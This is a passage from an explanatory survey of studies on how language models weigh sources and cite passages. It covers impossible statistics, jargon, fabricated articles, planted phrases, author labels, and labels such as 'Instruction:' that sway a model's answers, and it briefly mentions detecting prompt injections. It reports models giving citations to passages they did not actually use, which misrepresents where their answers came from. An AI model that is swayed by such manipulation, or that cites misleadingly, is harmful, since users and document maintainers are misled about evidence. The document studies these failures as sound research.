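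The isolated message and the full thread differ in two ways. The isolated message has no competing sources and comes with an instruction to look for errors, while the thread has competing sources and comes with only a request for an estimate. The instruction could matter by itself, since people often miss a mistake when summarising a report but find it when asked to proofread. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could request an estimate from the analyst's message alone, or a review of that message within the full thread. The verification prompts described below come close to the second test.

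### Differences between the domains

The 74% average combines three very different sets of results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of total influence. They measured how far the model's estimate moves when each source switches between its low and high figures, then divided the analyst's effect by the sum for all four sources. Equal weighting would give each source 25%. The table shows the analyst's share for five models. Unlike the index above, this measure also includes threads where the analyst has allies.

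| Model | Venture capital: method | Venture capital: valid statistics | Venture capital: impossible statistics | Marketing: method | Marketing: valid statistics | Marketing: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 58% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 52% | 56% | 58% |
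| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 65% | 92% | 92% |

In venture capital, the analyst influenced Opus and Sonnet no more with the impossible interval than with no statistics. Pradhan and Goley write that a rational agent should treat impossible statistics this way. The other three models discounted the interval only partly, and it still gave the analyst 53% to 64% of the extra influence that valid statistics did.

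The models' choice of the most credible source supports this reading. When the analyst stood alone in a venture capital thread, Opus chose the analyst as most credible 94% of the time if the analyst's report gave only a method, 98% if it included valid statistics and 52% if it included impossible ones. When asked which source it would rely on least, Opus never named the analyst in the first two cases, but named the analyst 31% of the time when the statistics were impossible. OLMo chose the analyst as most credible at least 97% of the time in all three cases.

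In marketing, impossible statistics had at least as much influence as valid ones. But the models rarely recognised the flaw even in isolation, so they mostly lacked the ability to detect it rather than failing to use that ability. The "impossible" p-value of 0.00003 may also be possible, because the lower limit on the p-value holds for a permutation test, which the analyst's message doesn't mention. The same message gives a return of 4.2 times the spending, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 5.3. An ordinary t-test of that result against breaking even, with 12 degrees of freedom, would give a p-value of about 0.00004, which is close to the "impossible" value and far below the "valid" 0.006.

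The public health results are the best evidence that models can spot a flaw without using it to judge credibility. Every model except GPT-5.4 usually identified the excessive correlation in isolation. In the thread, however, those five models chose the analyst as most credible at least as often when the correlation was 0.97 as when it was a valid 0.71. "Impossible" is a strong word for 0.97, because the ceiling of 0.75 depends on estimates of measurement error. A careful reader should be suspicious of 0.97 but can't rule it out by arithmetic alone, as they can with the interval.

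### Doubts in the reasoning

Pradhan and Goley had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the models' chains of thought in threads with impossible statistics. GPT-5.4 is missing because its interface doesn't return its reasoning.

| Model | Questioned the interval (venture capital) | Endorsed the analyst anyway | Questioned the correlation (public health) | Endorsed the analyst anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% | 65% | 1.7% | 89% |
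| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 48% | 2.3% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% | 77% | 6.3% | 96% |

The endorsement rates cover only the responses in which the model raised a doubt. In venture capital, about 85% of all Opus responses never questioned the interval, and about 10% questioned it but still endorsed the analyst.

A model can reasonably endorse the analyst after raising a doubt, for example if it treats the interval as a reporting error and the underlying estimate as still the best available. Some of the published excerpts are harder to defend. In a public health thread, Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting (a statistical model fitting the quirks of its data), then cited the same number as a strength. OLmo mentioned possible p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a striking result), then adopted the analyst's figure in full.

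The interval could have affected Opus's answers even when its reasoning contained no doubts about it. Such doubts appeared in the reasoning of only 15.4% of responses, yet the analyst's share of influence was 12 points lower than with valid statistics. If those responses don't account for the whole difference, the interval also reduced the analyst's influence in some responses that didn't mention a problem. Earlier sections described source details and user preferences that also influenced answers without being mentioned.

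These rates also depend on an imperfect classifier. In a check of 100 responses, the classifier flagged 21 as questioning the statistics and a human flagged 24, but only 13 were flagged by both. The overall rate may be about right even though many individual labels are wrong. One marketing excerpt refers to an estimate of 3.8% with an interval of 3.797–3.803%, but none of the marketing messages in the published materials contain those figures. The excerpt probably comes from another version of the experiment.

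### Probes for method and for validity

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of the two open-weight models, Qwen and OLMo, to see what the models represent internally. For each probe, they averaged the activations for each of two kinds of message and took the difference between the averages as a direction. The probe scores a new thread by how far its activations lie in that direction. One probe distinguishes a sound method from jargon, and another distinguishes valid from impossible statistics when the method is the same.

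They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another, because a probe that works in only one domain may have learned its particular words or digits. These are the average AUROCs at the eighth of 64 layers:

| What the probe distinguishes | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method from jargon, in the thread | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics, in the thread | 0.52 | 0.56 |
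| Valid from impossible statistics, in isolation | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The result for method held up in several checks. The jargon messages are shorter than the others, but removing the effect of length from OLMo's activations still left an AUROC of 0.79. Removing the effect of the number of technical terms left AUROCs of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo. The probe therefore detects more than length or the amount of jargon. Pradhan and Goley suggest that it may reflect whether the method suits the task. The signal weakens during the chain of thought, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.71 by the end.

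The validity result is less clear than the table suggests, because the last row uses a different scale, on which a probe that gets every case backwards counts as perfect. A probe trained on public health ranked every valid interval in venture capital as more suspicious than every impossible one, which gives an ordinary AUROC of 0. Pradhan and Goley converted this to 1 because the probe still separated the two groups completely. On the ordinary scale, the isolation averages would be about 0.40 and 0.46, which give no sign of a shared validity signal that the thread then suppresses.

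The paper attributes the reversal to the different kinds of flaw, too much precision in two domains and too high a correlation in the third. A simpler explanation may be that the probes detect the size or format of the numbers. The impossible version adds a tiny p-value in venture capital and replaces the valid p-value with a smaller one in marketing, but it has a larger correlation in public health. A probe that detects small numbers would therefore give the reverse result in public health.

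The thread did not remove all information about the impossible interval. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested within venture capital separated valid from impossible statistics with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe may have relied on the unusual digits or the added p-value, but the model could use either to tell the two messages apart. So although the probes found no general signal for "impossible number" in the thread, the models may still retain the specific information they would need to notice a flaw.

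### From the message to the estimate

To test whether the models use what the probes detect, Pradhan and Goley turned to causal tracing. They corrupted the tokens that describe the analyst's method and statistics with random noise, and measured the recovery after each restoration as

(E_restored − E_corrupted) / (E_clean − E_corrupted),

where E is the average first digit of the estimate, weighted by the model's probabilities. A recovery of 1 means that restoring one location brings back the original prediction completely.

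In Qwen, restoring the analyst's tokens had a large effect in the lower layers. In the upper layers, the position where the model writes its answer mattered more. The changeover occurred at about layers 46 to 52. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. A partial replication in OLMo, limited to venture capital, showed the same general pattern but smaller effects.

The first digit is a poor measure in some public health threads. An estimate of 10.5% starts with 1 and one of 2.8% starts with 2, so E can fall as the estimate rises. The venture capital results don't have this problem because their figures all have two digits.

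The analyst's tokens lost almost all their causal importance when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Pradhan and Goley interpret this as a gate, in which consensus reduces the effect of presentation. They warn that a model is easiest to manipulate when a persuasive source stands alone. Redundancy could also explain this result, as in deletion tests. If two other sources also give a high figure, the estimate will stay high even without the analyst's message. Under either explanation, a lone persuasive source could still mislead a model.

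Pradhan and Goley also measured how much each component of Qwen directly raised the score of the analyst's answer relative to the consensus. A sound method increased the total of these contributions, and jargon reduced it. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones did not reduce it comparably. This result adds little independent evidence, because Qwen's average index was 0.24 with both kinds of statistics. The direct contributions combine to produce the output, so an unchanged output already implies that their total changes little.

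A bigger limitation is the choice of models. Opus and Sonnet discounted the impossible interval most fully, but their internals are not public. An account based on Qwen and OLMo can't explain how Opus and Sonnet did it.

### Asking the models to check

If models have an ability they don't use, telling them to use it should help. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt in threads where the analyst stood alone. In a generic prompt, they asked the model to think critically about all sources. In a statistical prompt, they asked it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. In a checklist, they named the kinds of error in the experiment, including intervals too narrow for the sample, and told the model to give less weight to sources that failed the checks. The checklist tests how much prompting could achieve at best, since a real user wouldn't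 know the errors in advance.

The generic prompt did little. The table shows the index under the other two.

| Model | Impossible: no addition | Impossible: statistical prompt | Impossible: checklist | Valid: no addition | Valid: statistical prompt | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
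| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". They count a model as discerning only if its trust in impossible statistics falls while its trust in valid ones doesn't. But a model that becomes somewhat more cautious about valid statistics and much more cautious about impossible ones also gets better at telling them apart. The gap between the valid and impossible columns directly measures how well it does so.

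By that measure, the statistical prompt worked on Opus. It lowered the index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones, which widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.20. The gap changed by no more than 0.04 in the other five models, so the description "blanket" fits in their case.

The checklist widened the gap in all six models, least in OLMo (by 0.05) and most in Opus (by 0.21). GPT-5.4's index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by 0.04 for valid ones. In Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased trust in both kinds, but more in the valid kind. The paper gives no error margins for these changes, and the smallest could be noise. If the figures combine all three domains, they also include the marketing p-value, which most models couldn't identify even as reviewers. The effect on the impossible interval alone could then be larger.

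How much a model knew about the kind of problem also mattered in a related test with false news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) added a fabricated article to the material that forecasting systems read. The article reversed 60% of decisions in a system with a single search, and 39–46% in two deployed systems, where it was one of about 22 passages. When the model was asked about one article at a time, discarding every passage it flagged would have removed a third or more of the genuine news. But when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, it picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

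Pradhan and Goley's models did best when they reviewed one claim alone, while the forecasting model did best when it compared several articles. The type of flaw may explain the difference. An interval can contradict the sample size given in the same sentence, but an invented event may be internally consistent and look odd only beside other reports. The forecasting model also had the advantage of being told that there was one fabrication to find, which an ordinary user could not tell it.

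### Reasoning and further training

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley tested four models and report that the index for impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the index for valid ones, with chain of thought on or off. That doesn't quite match their prompting test, where Sonnet scored 0.64 and 0.72 with reasoning on, a gap of 0.08. Both sets of figures are averages over domains, so they are consistent with the discount that Sonnet applied in venture capital.

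They also followed OLMo through four stages of training after its initial training on text. The first stage used example answers, the second used preferences between answers, and the last two rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. The difference in index between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 in each of the first two stages, 0.05 in the third and 0.06 in the fourth. Pradhan and Goley describe it as near zero throughout, but it was reliably above zero in the last two stages. The difference between a sound method and jargon was much larger at every stage and reached 0.61 in the last.

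They suggest that this pattern comes from the training material. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model can learn that a well-described method tends to accompany good work without needing to check the numbers. Training on exercises with checkable answers also usually rewards the model for taking the numbers in the question as correct and reasoning from them. They propose training on problems where some premises are false and the model has to find which. They didn't test this, and such training could also make a model reject unusual but correct results.

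## Citations to passages the model did not use

A model reads source names and statistics in its input, but it writes citations itself, usually as numbers placed after statements to point to passages in the context. Readers tend to assume both that the cited passage supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also got the statement from that passage.

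Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the context has one passage stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead answers from what it learned in training and then searches for a passage that agrees, it may cite the same one. That citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this process post-rationalisation. If the model searches only for the word "Berlin", it may cite the nightlife passage, which makes the citation incorrect as well as unfaithful. A reader can't distinguish the first two cases because the model writes the same text in both.

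A correct but unfaithful citation still has some use, because a reader who opens the passage will find support for the statement. But it misleads readers who don't open the passage and take the citation as evidence that the model used it. It also misleads the people who maintain the documents, because correcting the passage won't correct an answer that didn't depend on it.

### Phrases planted in other passages

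Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer they took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it without any supporting facts into a different passage, and asked again. The model repeated the phrase in 63–70% of cases, depending on the condition.

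When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. But 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also left the phrase's original source in the context, so the model may have taken the answer from there and cited the altered passage as well. The result is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show that the answers came from parametric knowledge.

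A later test with pasted phrases found lower rates. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports that its baseline model followed the pasted phrases in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, the question set that Wallat and colleagues used. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and draws on ordinary web text, so a rate measured on one set of questions does not describe a model well.

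### Changing a value and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. They use counterfactual value substitution, a version of the substitution test described at the start. They look for a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. They label the claim contextual if the new answer gives the false value and parametric if it gives the original. They discard answers that give neither value, and skip any value that appears in the question, because the model could get it from there.

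In one case, altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on "June 29, 1967" and cited two passages. The date was wrong, but it came from the context. In another case, the altered passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model wrote 1037, the true year, and cited two passages that no longer contained it.

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, and gave the models five passages per question. Of the 426 labelled claims from Qwen2.5-7B, 391 matched the altered passages and 35 repeated the original value, which gives a parametric rate of 8.2%.

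| Model | Parametric claims | Labelled claims | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

In the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, probably because larger models remember more facts. The evidence for the rise comes mostly from the smallest and largest Qwen models, since the intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Llama-3.1-8B has a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor. All six models are small by current standards, so the test provides no direct evidence about the largest current models.

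### What the rate depends on

The rate also depends on how far the experimenter moves the date:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by 150 years, and the model may well have relied on the passage before the edit. Abbas and colleagues accept that the rate is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence, and they regard the rate for the smallest change as the closest to a measure of provenance. Part of that rate may still be resistance, since the rate was still falling as the changes became smaller.

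The test can also err in the other direction, because a model that follows an altered passage may not have needed the original one, as in the earlier example of the Orsley Bridge. The 8.2% is therefore the share of claims that followed the model's memory when it conflicted with the passage. The share of ordinary answers that come from memory could be higher or lower.

A citation may also be for something other than the altered value. Asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B answered Jerry Reed and cited three passages. It also mentioned the film's year, 1977, which the researchers had changed to 1952. The year came from memory, so the claim counts as parametric, but the passages may still have supplied the actor's name.

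The prompt also affects the rate. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten had no clear effect.

The first version of the test inflated the rate because Abbas and colleagues had edited the body of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title would seem to have remembered it. They found the error when people checking a sample of labels disagreed with 18 of 97, 15 of them because of the unedited titles. Editing the titles, and discarding cases where the original value was still visible in the question, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 22.3% to 15.7%. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with many answers each, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%,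 though the corrected figure is based on only three parametric claims.

The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this similarity for a stable finding across datasets.

### Answers that object to the source

Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted year, 2029, with citations, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of all the answers tested, it reported the altered value, also gave the original one, and objected to the source, which the test was not designed to handle. Qwen2.5-7B gave one such answer and Llama-3.1-8B gave five.

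Some planted years were in the future, which would reveal the edit, but most objections concerned ordinary years that the model could dispute only from memory. Its answers still included objections in 43 cases where the planted year differed from the original by only 2–5 years. The phrases used to detect objections came from this model's answers, so the count may miss differently worded objections from other models.

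For a user, this is arguably the best of the possible answers, because it reports what the source states and warns that the source may be wrong. But it fits badly into a test with two categories. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual, since they assert the altered value, and get a parametric rate of 13.3%. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20.0%, and counting them all as parametric would raise it to 46.7% (196 of 420). How these answers are counted therefore matters more than the difference between any two models in the table.

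The three annotators who checked the corrected labels had the same difficulty. Each judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the labels. A majority agreed on a verdict in 116 cases, and that verdict matched the label in 82.8% of them. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the label was contextual and the annotators chose parametric. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues think that the annotators mistook plainly false answers for the model's own errors. The annotators could also have reasoned, correctly, that the objection came from memory, even though the asserted date came from the passage.

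### Why support checks miss memory

If models cited only what they had taken from the passages, the absence of a citation would reveal a claim from memory. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters don't behave this way:

| Model | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 93% |
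| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 98% |

Citations are usually checked with an entailment model, a classifier that scores whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues gave one each claim and its cited passage, and tested whether low support scores identified the claims the language model had made from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.532, with an interval of 0.415 to 0.646, so the checker did no better than guessing. Three other entailment models did no better when they scored all the retrieved passages and kept the highest score.

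According to Abbas and colleagues, this happens because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim and the check succeeds. Their explanation is right for unedited passages, where a faithful and an unfaithful citation can pair the same claim with the same passage.

The 0.532 isn't evidence for this argument because the checker was given the altered passages. The edit had removed the original value, so none of the 35 parametric claims had a cited passage containing the value it asserted, compared with 96.5% of the cited contextual claims. Searching the cited passage for the value would have given an AUROC of about 0.98. The checker failed to detect that the years differed, perhaps because the rest of the sentence matched. A second weakness of support checks, then, is that a standard checker may miss a single wrong number even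 when the citation is plainly incorrect.

Cited passages that support a claim tend to influence it more than those that don't. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflows* (Dixon, Nortier and Noguer i Alonso, 2026) examined 1,467 pairs of claims and cited passages that people had labelled for support. It replaced each cited passage with a fixed control passage and measured how much the probability of the claim's tokens changed. In five model families, the median change was 4.8 to 8.2 times smaller for unsupported citations than for supported ones. But 31.2–38.0% of the supported citations also showed weak or unstable dependence on the passage. A failed support check is therefore a useful warning that the passage may have had little influence, but passing the check doesn't show that the model used the passage. Some of the weak cases may be harmless, because the model could have found the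 same fact in another passage.

### Deleting passages at random

Researchers who study attribution distinguish corroborative methods, which look for text that supports a statement, from contributive methods, which look for text that caused the model to produce it. ContextCite, the tool by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is contributive. The simplest contributive method, leave-one-out, applies the deletion test to each sentence in turn, so it needs one run of the model per sentence. It can miss facts that appear twice, because deleting one copy leaves the other.

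ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences. Let v be a list of ones and zeros that records which of the d sentences remain, and f(v) the probability that the model gives its original response R to that reduced context. The tool computes f(v) for a few dozen random lists, then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the language model's behaviour:

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

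The logarithm turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, which a sum can represent. The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of sentence i. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

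Suppose two sentences both give the bridge's opening year, and the left side of the formula falls by 4 only when both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. If each sentence has an even chance of being deleted, both will be missing in a quarter of the runs, and the best linear fit gives each a weight of 2 (slightly less with the penalty). Random deletion can therefore detect duplicates that leave-one-out misses.

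Deleting a passage from the context does not remove the same fact from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite separated parametric from contextual claims by Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.507, and leave-one-out with 0.541. They argue that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas substitution makes the model choose between two answers.

ContextCite can still succeed at its own task, which is to predict the effect of deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to look for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a document. It ranked the injected text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. The model wouldn't have produced the attacker's output without the injection, so no duplicate hid the injection's influence.

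### Predictions with and without the context

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims. They reimplemented most of the methods, so the figures tell us more about the quantity each method computes than about the published tools. The averages in the table are over all six models.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when the context is removed | 0.79 | 0.76–0.78 |
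| The same change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Effect of removing or isolating single passages | 0.59–0.67 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The best methods compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value. If the passages barely change those probabilities, the model was already confident without them, and the claim more likely came from its parameters. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens the signal, because only one of its dozen or so tokens carries the disputed value.

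Probabilities measured only with the passages present were of no use in five of the six models, and the sixth had just six parametric claims. Once a passage has supplied the year, the model is about equally confident whether or not it also remembers it. What identifies a parametric claim is the model's confidence before it sees the passages, which is a measure of what it knew. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how far that is from what it used:

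| Without any context, the model | Repeated the original value | Followed the altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| could give the original value | 29 | 191 |
| could not give it | 6 | 199 |

The model gave a parametric answer in 13.2% of cases where its parameters held the value, compared with 2.9% where they did not. It still followed the passages in 191 of the 220 cases where its parameters held the value. A detector that flagged all 220 would catch 29 of the 35 parametric claims, but 87% of its flags would be false. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC of the best signal fell to 0.65.

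A flag is worth raising only if its chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is how many times worse it is to miss a parametric claim than to raise a false flag. If the two errors are equally bad, flags must be right more than half the time, and no model's flags were right more than 45% of the time. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Flagging then cut the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but had no benefit for three of the other five models. A deployed detector also would not know which value to examine. When the detector had to score every number in an answer, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

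### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They asked it for single facts, such as the capital of Uganda, with one passage in the context, and told it never to cite information that it hadn't taken from the passage. In one run the passage read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was a similar sentence about something else. They then patched activations from one run into the other. They measured the effect using the logit of an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, minus the logit of a full stop, which ends the sentence without one.

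The word "Uganda" in the question was an important location. Copying the activations at that word was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs, so those activations must carry information about the passage. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this information as a mark that the passage mentions the same entity. Later layers combine the mark with other signals, and the citation depends on many components working together. Corrupting one attention head in the sixteenth layer removed more than 60% of the citation effect, while restoring any single head typically recovered only 10–30%.

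The activations at the answer were not among the most important for citing, as they should have been if citing depended on where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering and is based on shallow matching. They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the separation is an inference. Their irrelevant passages lacked both the entity and the answer, so the results don't show which of the two citing depends on. Testing a passage that mentions Uganda but not its capital would settle this.

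If models tend to cite passages that name the subject of the question, that would explain several of the results above. Command R+ cited planted phrases far more often in relevant passages, which are likely to mention the subject, than in random ones. The altered passages about the Seljuk Empire still named the empire, so a model that matched on the name would cite them for a date they no longer contained. This link is only plausible, because the experiments used different models.

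Van Dort and Heuss could also change the model's citing behaviour. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of the components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But when they applied the increase to the whole dataset, citations to irrelevant passages also became slightly more common. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, not whether the citation is faithful.

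### Labels that attract citations

If citing is partly separate from answering, a label on a passage could change the citations without changing the answer. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, tested this with three models by labelling each passage as written by a human or a language model. Each question came with up to ten passages, only one of which contained the answer. The next table covers passages that people had written. In one condition, the passage with the answer is labelled "LLM" and the others are labelled "Human". The other condition uses the same texts with the labels reversed. Precision is the share of a model's citations that go to the passage with the answer.

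| Model | Precision: answer labelled "LLM" | Precision: answer labelled "Human" | Correct answers: labelled "LLM" | Correct answers: labelled "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 52.3% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.7% | 57.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 69.1% | 79.4% | 78.4% |

All three models cited the right passage more reliably when it was labelled "Human". Across two question sets, the label's advantage was 3 to 18 points, both in precision and in the share of questions for which the model cited the right passage. The share of correct answers changed by at most 2.4 points. The same preference appeared when a language model had rewritten all the passages, so it follows the label and not the style of the text. The earlier finding about source details was the reverse, since they changed some answers although no response mentioned them.

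The scoring only checks whether the response contains the reference answer, which a model may have known already, so it could miss subtler changes to the text. The models are old, and the prompt told them that some documents came from humans and others from a language model, which may have made them treat the distinction as important. A more realistic version replaced "Human" with invented personal names and "LLM" with "AI", and the preference for human authors remained in every comparison, at 1.6 to 13.1 points. When all the passages had the same label, the label had no consistent effect, so a publisher who adds a human author's name to a page would gain citations mainly when the competing pages carry an AI label.

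## The same text labelled as evidence, instruction or memory

In the citation experiments, labelling a passage "Human" or "LLM" changed which passages models cited but barely changed their answers. Other labels, such as "Reference:", "Instruction:" or "Example:", indicate what a text is for. Software often puts these labels in front of the text it adds to a context, and many developers treat them as formatting. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether such a label changes a model's answer when the text after it stays the same.

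### One wrong statement under several labels

They took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and used it in every condition. The prompt began with a label and a statement such as "The answer is (A). Store of value", followed by the question, the options and an instruction to give only the option letter.

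The labels were "Instruction:", "Reference:", "Evidence:", "Note:", "Hint:", "Example:" and the invented word "Zorple:", though not every model received all of them. One condition presented the statement without a label, and another left out the statement to measure how many questions the model could answer without it.

If wᵢ is the planted option for question i, and ŷᵢ(ℓ) is the model's answer under label ℓ, the adoption rate over n questions is

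MAR(ℓ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(ℓ) = wᵢ],

the share of questions on which the model gives the planted option. Each question has the same planted option under every label, so differences between labels can't come from some wrong options being more plausible than others.

| Model | Correct without the statement | Adopted: no label | Adopted: "Instruction:" | Adopted: "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
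| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 adopted the planted option under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 questions, and the reverse never happened. Across the four models, "Example:" lowered adoption by 39 to 61 points, and "Instruction:" raised it by 12 to 30 points. If Qwen spread its wrong answers evenly over the nine wrong options, it would choose the planted one by chance on about 6% of questions without any statement, so "Example:" may have removed nearly all of the statement's influence on that model.

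The other labels follow no clear order. GPT-5.5's adoption rose to 80.2% with "Reference:", but with "Evidence:" it was 71.6%, about the same as with no label. Llama adopted the statement most often (88.4%) with the nonsense label "Zorple:". Zhu and colleagues therefore claim only a coarse pattern, with "Example:" at the bottom, rather than a ranking that holds for every model.

The same wrong answer can also result from different behaviour. A model that outputs A after "Instruction: The answer is (A)" may be following an instruction to write A. When the label is "Reference:", the model is more plausibly treating the text as evidence that A is correct. The experiment counts both cases as adoption.

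### How the statement's form changes the effect

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with the statement placed in a short passage ("A background passage states that the answer is (A)"). In another version, they removed the option letters and asked for an answer in words.

| Form | No label | "Reference:" | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 72.4% | 80.2% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
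| Statement in a passage | 29.8% | 39.4% | 39.2% | 23.2% |
| Answer in words | 15.2% | 76.0% | 52.6% | 5.2% |

Turning the statement into a passage lowered adoption under "Instruction:" by 56 points, while changing the passage's label changed adoption by at most 16 points. With answers in words, however, the label still made a difference of 71 points. Adoption under "Instruction:" also fell below adoption under "Reference:" with these answers, perhaps because the model was no longer told to output a particular letter.

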